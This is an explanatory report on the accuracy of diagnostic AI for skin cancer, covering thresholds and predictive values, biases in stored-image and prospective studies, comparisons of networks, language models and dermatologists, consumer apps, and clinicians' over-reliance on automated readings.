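# The reliability of diagnostic AI and the risk that clinicians over-trust its readings

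## What a diagnostic AI reports and how its accuracy is measured

Diagnostic AI is software that has learned from examples to report a diagnosis, or a risk of disease, from a patient's data. The data may be a photograph of a mole, an X-ray, a heart tracing or a written case history. Computers have advised doctors for decades, but most of the older programs followed rules that experts wrote in advance, such as a warning when two drugs interact. The developers of a diagnostic AI instead collect thousands of past cases labelled with the right answer, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and often nobody can work out what it is. The program's behaviour therefore depends on its training data, as Challen (2019) points out in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*.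 Its accuracy suffers when a patient is unlike the people in that data.

A diagnostic AI produces a reading for each patient, such as "benign" or "atrial fibrillation" (an irregular heart rhythm). Some readings are wrong. When a clinician uses the reading to make the decision, an error harms the patient only if the clinician accepts it, so the patient's safety depends on both the software and the clinician checking it.

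### From photograph to reading

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, sorts suspicious skin lesions (moles, patches and lumps) for several hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. After a family doctor refers a patient, a photographer or healthcare assistant takes a picture of the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscope, a lighted magnifying lens that makes structures in the skin easier to see. The software analyses the picture and returns one of seven labels: melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths; two cancers that are more common; three kinds of lesion that carry some risk of cancer; or benign. NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments and devices, says in *The technologies* that a patient with a "benign" reading leaves the urgent cancer pathway and a dermatologist reviews all other cases.

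A diagnostic AI calculates a number from the picture before it gives a label. *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* describes how to calculate one such number in another program, Model Dermatology, which produces an output for each of 184 skin conditions. Its malignancy score is the sum of the outputs for cancers plus 0.2 times the outputs for precancerous conditions. For example, a lesion might get 0.06 for melanoma, 0.02 for basal cell carcinoma (a common, slower cancer) and 0.10 for actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch), with the rest on harmless conditions. Its score would be 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.10. Although this score looks like a probability, more or fewer than a tenth of all lesions that score 0.10 may turn out to be cancer.

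Developers set a threshold to turn the score into a reading. The same score for this lesion gives "refer" with a threshold of 0.05 and "benign" with a threshold of 0.20. Developers usually choose it by running the program on cases with known diagnoses and lowering the threshold until a target share of the cancers scores above it. For DERM the target was at least 95% of melanomas, according to *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023), an evaluation that Skin Analytics funded and partly wrote. When a lesion crosses more than one threshold, DERM reports the most dangerous label, so a clinician who takes the label for the most likely diagnosis has misunderstood it. For example, a lesion that is more likely to be a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth, is still labelled "melanoma" if it crosses the melanoma threshold.

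Some products word the reading more cautiously. *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system* describes a prototype of Dermalyser, a melanoma program that returns either "Melanoma cannot be excluded" or "No signs of Melanoma". DermaSensor, a device that analyses scattered light instead of a photograph, displays "Investigate Further" or "Monitor". According to the regulatory text that Innolitics reproduces, it adds a score from 1 to 10 only when the result is "Investigate Further". A doctor who gets "Monitor" therefore cannot tell whether the lesion was just below the threshold or far below it.

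### Counting right and wrong readings

To measure how often the readings are right, researchers compare each one with the result of a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether the disease is present without relying on the software. For skin cancer, this is usually a biopsy: a doctor removes tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. Each reading then falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, cancers the software flagged), false negatives (FN, cancers it cleared), false positives (FP, harmless lesions it flagged) and true negatives (TN, harmless lesions it cleared). The usual measures are ratios of these counts. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, gives the first two in this form.

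- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of people with the disease whom the test flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of people without the disease whom the test clears.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that really have the disease.
- Negative predictive value = TN / (TN + FN), the share of cleared cases that really are free of it.

If a program with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% assesses 10,000 lesions, of which 2% are melanomas, it flags 190 of the 200 melanomas and misses 10. It clears 7,840 of the other 9,800 lesions and raises a false alarm on 1,960. These figures are realistic. When the second version of DERM ran at a Birmingham hospital trust, about 2.2% of the lesions were melanomas and the specificity for melanoma was 80.9%. The table gives the hypothetical program's results when 2% of lesions are melanomas and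 when 10% are. The higher share might occur in a clinic whose patients another doctor has already screened.

| Per 10,000 lesions | 2% melanoma | 10% melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 190 | 950 |
| Melanomas missed | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms | 1,960 | 1,800 |
| Harmless lesions cleared | 7,840 | 7,200 |
| Positive predictive value | 8.8% | 34.5% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.87% | 99.31% |
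| Negative predictive value of clearing every lesion unseen | 98% | 90% |

The software is identical in both columns, with the same threshold and the same sensitivity and specificity, yet a flag means something quite different. At 2% a flagged lesion is harmless more than nine times in ten. At 10% it is melanoma about one time in three. With p for the share of lesions that are melanomas, the general formula is

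positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)),

and when p is small the second term in the denominator, the false alarms, swamps the first.

The negative predictive value in the bottom row, 99.87%, is less than two percentage points above the 98% that a rule would score by clearing every lesion without looking at any of them, since 98% of the lesions are harmless. Under the FDA guidance, a test has no diagnostic value when its sensitivity equals one minus its specificity, and this rule meets that condition with a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, describes the same problem with X-rays and scans, where a high negative predictive value can coexist with poor sensitivity for subtle disease. Anyone judging whether a "benign" reading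 is safe should ask first for the sensitivity, and then for the number of cancers among the cleared lesions.

### What moving the threshold costs

Lowering the threshold catches more cancers and raises more false alarms. Suppose that in the 2% example a lower line brings sensitivity to 99% and specificity down to 60%. The program now misses 2 melanomas instead of 10, and false alarms double to 3,920, which works out at 245 extra false alarms for each extra melanoma found. A higher line with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% cuts the false alarms to 490 and misses 40 melanomas. (These pairs are invented, but the direction of the trade is general.)

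The trade-off between sensitivity and specificity also occurs without AI. Eye specialists have a points system called MOLES for growths at the back of the eye. *Comparison of MOLES and MelAInoma for Differentiating Small Choroidal Melanomas from Nevi* reports that raising its referral threshold from one point to three reduced sensitivity from 98% to 75% and increased specificity from 17% to 53%.

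Setting the threshold for an alarm requires a judgement about harm, not just a calculation. A false alarm leads to a clinic appointment and perhaps a biopsy and some worry, whereas a missed melanoma may be fatal. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) observe in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that dermatologists err on the side of caution with doubtful moles, which lowers their apparent accuracy but protects their patients. Tuning a program only to maximise the number of right answers gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, so the program can appear more accurate than dermatologists while missing more cancers.

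To compare programs without fixing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. The area under this receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the AUC, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. The AUC is a convenient summary but a poor guide to how many lesions a program will flag. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* reports that the winning program in a competition on whole-body skin images reached an AUC of 0.967. Because very few of the spots on a person's skin were cancers, the program still flagged about 52 lesions for each cancer when set to catch 80% of cancers, and 98 when set to catch 90%.

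### How a measured accuracy can mislead

Every published sensitivity is an estimate, and its precision depends on how many people in the study had the disease. Adding healthy subjects does not make it more precise. The FDA guidance gives an example with 220 subjects, 51 of whom have the condition. The test finds 44 of the 51, a sensitivity of 86.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 74.3% to 93.2%.

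Testing more subjects does not reduce systematic error, and three sources of it recur in the evidence on diagnostic AI. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the patients it is now used on. Challen and colleagues expected it, for instance, in a program that had learned from lesions biopsied in clinics and was then used to screen the general population. Spectrum bias distorts measured accuracy when the tested cases are easier or harder than those seen in practice, as when a study compares plainly healthy people with severely ill ones and leaves out the doubtful cases. Verification bias distorts measured accuracy when only some cases, often the suspicious ones, get the reference standard.

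The worked example shows how large verification bias can be. If doctors biopsy only the lesions that the program flagged, they find 190 melanomas and calculate a sensitivity of 100%, because the ten melanomas that the program missed are never counted. If they also biopsy a random tenth of the 7,850 cleared lesions, they find on average one more melanoma. It represents ten, so the corrected sensitivity is 190 out of 200, the true 95%. The FDA recommends a correction of this kind when testing everyone is impractical. This is usually the case in skin cancer, because doctors cannot ethically cut out thousands of harmless-looking moles. The DERM evaluation therefore used biopsy to confirm cancers, but accepted a dermatologist's opinion for many benign lesions.

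A clinician's opinion is a weaker reference standard than tissue examination, and it is weakest when based on the same image the software analysed. The study then measures only how well the software and the clinician agree, and both can be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental X-ray software, cites labels with a sensitivity of only 0.27 against tissue under the microscope. A program that reproduced those labels perfectly would miss nearly three quarters of the disease.

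### Where the reading enters care

The same software can be safer or more dangerous depending on who examines the patient and when. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes second-reader use, in which the clinician interprets a medical image as usual and only then sees the areas the software has marked as suspicious. In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023), dermatologists estimated the chance of melanoma and chose a treatment plan before they saw the AI's score, and again afterwards. Because the clinician forms a view first, any disagreement with the software is visible. DermaSensor's US authorisation (Innolitics copy, 2024) likewise makes the device an adjunct for doctors without specialist skin training who have already found a suspicious lesion.

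In concurrent use, the AI's output is available from the start. This saves time, but the clinician may never form an opinion without it. Both arrangements are types of assisted use, in which a human sees every case and makes every decision, and the argument for safety depends on that human noticing errors.

Triage is harder to classify. If the software only reorders the queue so that suspicious X-rays reach the radiologist first, a person still reads them all, but if cleared cases leave the queue, the use is autonomous for those cases. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* discusses systems that separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays without direct involvement of a radiologist. Such systems are clearly appealing when disease appears in as few as 1% of the images. In autonomous use, a specialist reviews the flagged cases and catches false alarms, but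 nobody checks the cleared cases for missed disease.

NICE describes DERM as a tool that can work automatically or with a "second read", in which a professional reviews the software's reading. This is the reverse of the order in the FDA's phrase. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reports that NICE requires a professional to review every case in which the patient has black or brown skin. In the 2% example, a dermatologist who reviews all the "benign" readings has 7,850 lesions to check, of which 10 are melanomas, or one wrong reading in 785.

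### Over-trust

A reviewer in that position may stop looking properly. Researchers use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated reading in place of one's own search for evidence. The classic clinical case is the heart tracing. Challen and colleagues note that wrong computer advice has swayed clinicians who were looking at the same trace. Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually been right. In a hypothetical example they give, a normally reliable program is shown a lesion unlike those it was trained on and reports a low risk of cancer with high confidence, and a busy clinician accepts the result. The two overlap, but automation bias concerns how someone weighs a particular reading, while complacency is a habit that develops over many readings.

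The resulting mistakes are of two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated reading. *Black Box Warning* describes clinicians who accepted false computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, and some of their patients then received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants overlooked dangerous prescribing mistakes more often when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software. For a skin clinic, the 1,960 false alarms could lead to commission errors, mostly unneeded biopsies, and the 10 missed melanomas to omission errors.

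We therefore need evidence on both how often the reading is wrong and how often the clinician catches the error. If a program misses 10 melanomas and the clinicians catch 8 of them, 2 patients go home with an undetected cancer. If a better program misses only 5, but clinicians have come to rely on it and catch just 1 of them, then 4 patients go home with an undetected cancer.

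## Skin cancer AI tested on stored images

Most published accuracy figures for skin cancer AI come from stored-image studies, in which researchers run a program on pictures that clinics collected earlier. The best known is *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, which Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford published in 2017. They took Inception v3, a network Google had built to recognise everyday objects, and trained it further on 129,450 images of skin disease. Inception v3 is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes a picture through layers of small filters. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns. Esteva's team compared the retrained network with 21 dermatologists on pictures of biopsied lesions. They concluded that it worked "with a level of competence comparable to dermatologists", as Cerrato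 quotes them in an article for the Mayo Clinic Platform.

Each set of pictures contained two kinds of lesion, such as melanomas and ordinary moles, and the dermatologists said from the picture alone whether they would biopsy the lesion or reassure the patient. Later contests kept this format but enlarged it. In *Man against machine* (2018), Haenssle and colleagues showed 100 dermoscope images to 58 dermatologists, who on average found 86.6% of the melanomas and correctly identified 71.3% of the harmless moles. At the same sensitivity, the CNN correctly identified 82.5% of the harmless moles. A year later, Tschandl and colleagues compared 511 readers with 139 algorithms on batches of 30 images, with seven possible diagnoses. The three best algorithms got about 25 of the 30 right, while doctors with more than ten years' experience got about 19. "Dermatologist-level" therefore meant that a program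 matched or beat the average doctor at choosing from a short list of diagnoses, with little or no information beyond a picture.

### How an image collection can flatter a program

The organisers of these contests took most of their images from the archives of specialist centres, where staff had already chosen which lesions to photograph, kept the usable images and settled the diagnoses. The resulting image sets tended to leave out lesions whose diagnosis was uncertain or not on the contests' list of diagnoses, which are the lesions clinicians find difficult.

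Tschandl's contest also tested how much the source of the images mattered. The experts trailed the three best algorithms by 11.4 percentage points on images from sources that had also supplied the training data, but by only 3.6 on images from other sources. A later comparison, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in May 2022, included diseases that the algorithms had not been trained on. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer* reports that accuracy fell on unfamiliar kinds of image and unfamiliar conditions. Practical Dermatology's *Apps to detect skin cancer not ready for prime time* puts accuracy at 59% on average and 6% for a diagnosis absent from the training data. The 6% is less surprising given that a program that must choose from a fixed list has no good way to answer "something else", so it gives an unlisted disease one of the listed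 names.

A second fault lies in how developers split a collection into images for training and images for testing. The test is unreliable if both parts contain the same lesions. HAM10000, a public collection used to train many skin programs, holds 10,015 images of only 7,470 lesions, because clinics often photograph a lesion more than once. A random split of the images therefore puts some lesions in both parts. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh found this overlap in DermaMNIST, a popular benchmark derived from HAM10000. Suppose that a network gets 70% of new lesions right and all of the lesions it has seen before. If a fifth of the test images show lesions it has seen, its measured accuracy is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. Developers can avoid this error by splitting the images by patient, which takes little extra work.

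Cues outside the lesion are harder to remove. Doctors often draw round a suspicious mole with a surgical pen or lay a ruler beside it, especially when they fear cancer. Because training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, a network may learn to rely on the ink as well as the mole. Suppose that 60% of the melanomas in an archive carry ink and 10% of the harmless moles do. A rule that classifies every inked lesion as a melanoma then has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, without using any information about the skin. In a clinic that photographs lesions before marking them, the same rule finds no melanomas.

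In 2019, Winkler and colleagues measured how ink on the skin affected a network already on sale in Europe. They used images of 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without violet skin markings. Without the ink, the network found 22 melanomas and raised 17 false alarms. With it, the network found all 23 but raised 58 false alarms, so specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. When the researchers cropped the inked pictures down to the lesion, false alarms fell to 3, fewer than in the unmarked pictures, which suggests that the surrounding skin had caused false alarms even without ink. Members of Esteva's group had reported a year earlier that their algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant when a ruler was in the picture. The problem persists in newer programs. Yesil Science's blog post *AI model detects melanoma with high accuracy* (2026) describes a recent melanoma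 program that was accurate but relied on the borders of its images.

When an archive contains few images of dark skin, a program can fail on dark-skinned patients and still have good average accuracy. Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested existing programs on 656 images of biopsied lesions, balanced by skin tone. A rebuilt version of Esteva's network flagged 69% of the malignant lesions on the lightest skin and 23% on the darkest. Model Dermatology, the program with 184 outputs, flagged 41% and 12%. Dermatologists judging from photographs also did worse on dark skin. This affects training as well as comparison, because many collections use a dermatologist's opinion as the label. The gap closed when the researchers trained the programs further on part of the balanced set, which is fairly good evidence that the data caused the gap and that developers can fix it.

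Skin cancer programs were still generally less accurate on darker skin in 2025. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025), a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found an average AUC of 0.89 on lighter skin and 0.82 on darker. This means the programs ranked a cancer below a harmless lesion 11% of the time on lighter skin and 18% on darker. The estimate is rough, because the review counts six studies with results by skin tone but cites only three. It also included studies that used dermatologists' opinion as the reference standard. If those dermatologists were less accurate on dark skin, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

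### Harder cases and 652 physicians

Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues designed a study to avoid the first of these faults. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*, published in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026, used 1,117 cases from an online dermoscopy test. The cases deliberately included rare and atypical tumours, and image quality varied as it does in clinics. According to *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026), each case came with the patient's details, the history of the lesion, an ordinary photograph and a dermoscope image. Between March 2023 and August 2025, 652 physicians completed 1,092 rounds of the test, choosing among nine diagnostic categories.

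The test compared three programs, a first-generation CNN and two versions of PanDerm. PanDerm is a foundation model, a large network that learns general features from a very big collection of data before its developers adapt it to particular tasks. One version received only the dermoscope image, and the other also received the ordinary photograph and the patient's details.

| Reader | Correct diagnosis among nine categories |
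|---|---|
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with over 10 years of dermoscopy | 74.2% |
| First-generation CNN | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermoscope image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photograph and patient details | 66.3% |

The older CNN, the type that had won the earlier contests, scored lower than even the beginners. The image-only PanDerm beat physicians with less than three years' experience, did about as well as those with three to ten, and was significantly less accurate than the most experienced group, though by only two points. A program's apparent advantage over doctors therefore depends heavily on which doctors took part and how hard the cases were.

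PanDerm did worse with more information, although a program might be expected to benefit from it as physicians do when they use a patient's age or a lesion's history to decide between two similar pictures. *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (Dermatology Times, 2026) reports that the researchers attributed this partly to distribution shift, because the ordinary photographs in the test were more complex than those the model had learned from. They also thought that acral melanomas, which grow on the palms, soles and nail beds, were underrepresented. These account for a larger share of melanomas in people with dark skin. The study provided little evidence about such patients because most of its patients had European ancestry, and most of its physicians were French.

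The ranking changes when the question is only whether a lesion is malignant. The image-only PanDerm had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the physicians' pooled judgement, and it correctly identified 94% of the benign lesions, compared with 65% for the physicians. The most experienced dermatologists had the highest sensitivity of any group, which is consistent with their usual caution about doubtful moles.

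PanDerm missed roughly three in ten malignant lesions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, and its specificity was 94%, so its sensitivity must have been about 70%. That would be a poor result for a service that sends patients home on a benign reading; the makers of DERM aimed to detect at least 95% of melanomas. A lower threshold would catch many more cancers. If the scores of benign and malignant lesions follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.91 allows a sensitivity above 90% at the physicians' specificity of 65%. PanDerm could apparently separate the two groups better than the physicians, but its threshold was set so high that it missed many cancers in order to avoid false alarms.

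Dermatology Times describes the physicians as more sensitive than the AI, but their average balanced accuracy of 0.65 and specificity of 65% imply a sensitivity of about 65%, slightly below PanDerm's. The claim seems sound for the experts but doubtful for the physicians as a whole. The first author of the paper introducing PanDerm also co-wrote this comparison, which would be more concerning if PanDerm had ranked first.

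Anriot and Thomas proposed that AI should act as a safety net for beginners and a second reader for tired experts. They still called it "crucial" to keep teaching family doctors to recognise skin cancer and training dermatologists to become experts (quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). If they are right about the safety net, the beginners who gain most from a program that outperforms them will also be least able to tell when it is wrong.

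### General-purpose models against a small network

PanDerm was designed to read skin images, but many people, including doctors, now put medical questions to general-purpose chatbots that also accept pictures. In October 2026, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch compared two of these, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with a small specialised network in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026). The network was Inception v3, the design Esteva's team had used. Lynch trained it further on 68,011 public skin images, which took about twenty minutes on a single chip, and it is small enough to run in a phone's browser.

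He drew 200 biopsied lesions at random from MILK10k, a public collection in which every lesion has both an ordinary photograph and a dermoscope image. Half were lesions for which a doctor should not discharge the patient, and half were harmless. To prevent the kind of leak described above, he removed all other pictures of these lesions and patients from the training data. The two language models received both images but no history, and had to pick one of six diagnoses or answer "unsure". The network chose from the same six diagnoses.

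| True diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Harmless mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All correct | 200 | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

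With a second guess allowed, the network correctly identified 173 of the 200 lesions, and the language models 134 and 138. A difference of about 40 lesions in 200 is too large to attribute to chance. None of the three was good at naming melanoma, and the difference there could be due to chance, since 13 of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 61%, and 8 of 30 with one from 14% to 44%.

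GPT-6 Astra identified all 25 basal cell carcinomas, but it gave that diagnosis 75 times, which makes its perfect score less impressive. Claude Fable 5.1 similarly overdiagnosed actinic keratosis, giving that label 53 times when only 20 lesions had the condition. Because some wrong labels are much more dangerous than others, Lynch also asked the language models whether the patient could safely go home with no treatment, biopsy or follow-up. Both models mistook a thin invasive melanoma on an ear for a seborrhoeic keratosis and said that the patient could be discharged. Both also mistook a seborrhoeic keratosis on a leg for an actinic keratosis and advised against discharge, which would mean an unnecessary appointment for the patient.

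The three programs are harder to rank by their risk of sending a patient home with cancer than by their headline figures. GPT-6 Astra called 14 of the 30 melanomas basal cell carcinomas. That diagnosis is wrong, but a patient who receives it stays in care and will probably have a biopsy. The small network got 17 melanomas wrong and labelled 14 of those as harmless (8 as moles and 6 as seborrhoeic keratoses). A clinic that discharged patients on the named diagnosis alone would have sent home 14 melanoma patients with the network and at most 8 with GPT-6 Astra. A sensible clinic using the network would instead discharge only patients whose lesions had a very low malignancy score.

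In another of Lynch's examples, GPT-6 Astra misdiagnosed an invasive melanoma with very little pigment as a basal cell carcinoma and gave its confidence as 95%. That figure would not have supported a clinician's doubts about the lesion.

This was one dermatologist's test, with one prompt and default settings. A prompt that gave the patient's age and the history of the lesion, or that asked for caution, might have changed the results in either direction, though the extra information did not help PanDerm. The network was trained on pictures from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which also released MILK10k, so the choice of images favoured it somewhat even though the lesions were new to it. Every harmless lesion in the set had worried somebody enough to remove it, so all three programs probably raised more false alarms than they would on ordinary moles. These limitations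 do not make the language models, in the form that Lynch tested, suitable for reading skin lesions, but they do make 62% and 42% poor estimates of what any of the three programs would score in a clinic.

### Ten apps with no clinician in between

People who check their own moles with a phone app have no clinician to catch its mistakes. NEJM Clinician describes a 2013 test in which a University of Pittsburgh team gave four apps pictures of 60 melanomas and 128 benign lesions. The apps' sensitivity ranged from 6.8% to 98.1%, and the highest came from the only app that sent the pictures to a dermatologist. In *Algorithm based smartphone apps for assessment of the risk of skin cancer*, Freeman (2020) reviewed nine studies and found the apps' accuracy "variable and unreliable".

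Murad Alam of Northwestern University and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten AI apps available in April 2026 and published the results in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that December. They used two photographs from each of 193 patients, 110 with benign lesions and 83 with cancerous or precancerous ones. They tested whether any app reached both a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

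*AI apps were poor at recognising skin cancer* (Gomenyuk, 2026), a Russian news report, puts the apps' sensitivity for cancerous and precancerous lesions at 42.2% to 96.4% (35 to 80 of the 83 lesions) and their specificity at 0% to about 80%. Two apps met the sensitivity benchmark and one met the specificity benchmark, but none met both. An app with 0% specificity flags every harmless lesion, so its alarms don't help distinguish cancers from harmless lesions, however many cancers it detects.

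*Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (Yu, 2026) quotes Angela Lamb, a dermatologist not involved in the study, on an app that missed all 20 biopsy-proven melanomas. Two other apps had a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of at most 15%, so they also flagged at least 85% of the lesions that were not melanoma. With only 20 melanomas in the test, an app that finds them all may still have a true sensitivity as low as 83%. The result for the app that missed all 20 is more conclusive, because its true sensitivity is unlikely to be above 17%.

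The benchmarks are lenient for an app in public use. About 43% of the test lesions were cancerous or precancerous, a far higher share than among the spots people photograph at home. If an app met both benchmarks exactly and 1 in 100 of the lesions its users photographed was malignant, then out of 1,000 lesions it would flag 9 of the 10 cancers and 198 harmless spots. Only about 1 in 23 flagged lesions would be malignant. The person whose cancer it missed would be reassured and might not see a doctor. Home photographs are likely to make the app less accurate. In *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, the average AUC fell from 0.90 in specialist settings to 0.85 in community care and 0.81 on smartphones.

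### What stored images leave out

Researchers have good reasons to keep testing with stored images. A clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas must examine about 1,500 lesions to find 30 melanomas, while Lynch could draw 30 from an archive in an afternoon. The rare tumours that Anriot's team included would take far longer to collect in a clinic. Stored images also let hundreds of doctors and several programs judge the same cases, which is the fairest way to rank programs against each other, and no patient is at risk if a program is useless. A trial on patients would be hard to justify for an app that misses every melanoma in a set of photographs.

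A good score on stored images is weaker evidence than a bad one, because most faults in image collections raise the score. But a set that contains only biopsied lesions lacks the easy harmless ones, which makes specificity look worse than it would be in practice. No fixed correction works for every published score, since the size and even the direction of the correction depend on how the researchers chose the cases. The only way to determine it is to run the program on patients as they arrive.

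Testing on stored images is also unfair to doctors. In a clinic, a dermatologist can feel a lesion, ask whether it has changed, compare it with the patient's other moles and see the patient again in three months. When Haenssle's team gave their 58 dermatologists close-up photographs and clinical information as well as the dermoscope images, average sensitivity rose from 86.6% to 88.9% and specificity from 71.3% to 75.7%. The doctors' specificity remained below the network's, but they were still working from a screen.

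The largest omission is that these tests did not measure how the doctor and the program perform together. They answered separately, and their separate scores are not enough to calculate how many cancers both would miss. If a program and a dermatologist each miss 10% of melanomas and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of melanomas will be missed by both. If they miss the same pale, thin melanomas, the figure may be close to 10%, and the second reader adds almost nothing. Researchers could calculate this overlap from the case-by-case answers that reader contests already collect, and it would be more useful than another average. Even this figure would be a best case, because it assumes that a dermatologist who correctly identified a melanoma would not change the diagnosis after seeing the word "benign" on the screen.

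## Skin cancer AI tested on arriving patients and in live services

In studies of patients arriving at a clinic, AI has detected melanoma about as well as dermatologists, but the estimate is imprecise. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (2026), by Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, combined 11 prospective studies covering more than 2,500 patients and 50 dermatologists. On average, the programs found 80.9% of melanomas and dermatologists found 78.6%. The programs correctly cleared 75.6% of other lesions, compared with 75.2% for dermatologists. The 95% confidence interval for the programs' sensitivity runs from 63.6% to 94.5%, so they may miss between 5 and 36 of every 100 melanomas. That interval is too wide to conclude that the programs and dermatologists are equally accurate, even though the analysis found no detectable difference.

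The average combines ten results from the five studies that tested AI, with sensitivities from 16.4% to 100%. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues weighted the ten equally, so a result from 18 melanomas counted as much as one from 140. Four of the ten came from the evaluation of DERM that Skin Analytics funded and partly wrote. Leaving out those four lowers the average sensitivity to 69.5%, while leaving out only the lowest of the ten raises it to 88.1%.

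That worst result came from a 2023 study by Menzies and colleagues, in which one program found 9 of 55 melanomas and another found 28, while expert dermatologists found 34. Both programs reported the most likely of seven diagnoses, so a lesion rated 40% likely to be melanoma and 45% likely to be a harmless mole would be reported as a mole, even though a dermatologist would act on a 40% chance of melanoma. The programs correctly ruled out melanoma in 98.3% and 94.0% of the other lesions, compared with 85.5% for the experts, so flagging melanoma at a lower probability would probably have helped.

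In all three studies that tested AI and dermatologists on the same patients, AI raised fewer false alarms and found a similar or smaller share of the melanomas. Part of the gap in false alarms comes from how MacLellan and colleagues (2021) scored the dermatologists. They counted every lesion a dermatologist wanted to remove as a melanoma diagnosis, though doctors remove many lesions just to be sure, and this lowered the dermatologists' specificity to 29.3%. All the programs were convolutional neural networks. The newer PanDerm clearly beat programs of this type in the stored-case test that LaGrego describes, so the averages may understate what current programs can do.

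### How preselection changes the figures

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues rated most of the 11 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because nine included only pigmented or mole-like lesions, or lesions that a doctor already suspected of being melanoma. Nine also classified lesions only as "melanoma" or "not melanoma", although clinicians have to tell melanoma from many other conditions, including other cancers. Nine did not report whether the pathologists knew the dermatologist's opinion when they examined the tissue.

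Testing a program only on lesions that doctors have preselected as suspicious tends to raise its sensitivity and lower its specificity. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 lesions, 20 of them melanomas, and doctors enter 200 in a study because they look suspicious. These include 17 of the melanomas. The doctors leave out the other 3 because they look like ordinary moles, which probably makes them harder for the program to detect too. If the program flags 15 of the 17 suspicious melanomas and 1 of the 3 inconspicuous ones, its sensitivity is 88% in the study but 80% in the clinic. Among the harmless lesions, it might clear 110 of the 183 suspicious ones and 717 of the 797 ordinary ones. Its specificity is then 60% in the study and 84% in the clinic. Preselection can therefore make a program look safer than it is, because patient safety depends mostly on sensitivity.

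The DERM evaluation was one of the two studies without this restriction, although family doctors had already chosen which patients to refer.

### Dermatologists who saw the AI's score

Only one of the 11 studies reported a sensitivity for dermatologists working with AI. In 2023, Winkler and colleagues had 22 dermatologists assess 228 lesions on 188 patients, with and without scores from a commercial neural network.

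| Reader | Melanomas found (of 38) | Other lesions cleared (of 190) |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 32 | 137 |
| Network alone | 31 | 169 |
| Dermatologists with the network | 38 | 159 |

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues report a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 83.7% for the assisted dermatologists. The sensitivity figure appears to be a mistake. The counts in their chart of results, which the table above uses, include no missed melanomas, so the sensitivity was 100%. The 91.9% is the balanced accuracy, the average of 100% and 83.7%.

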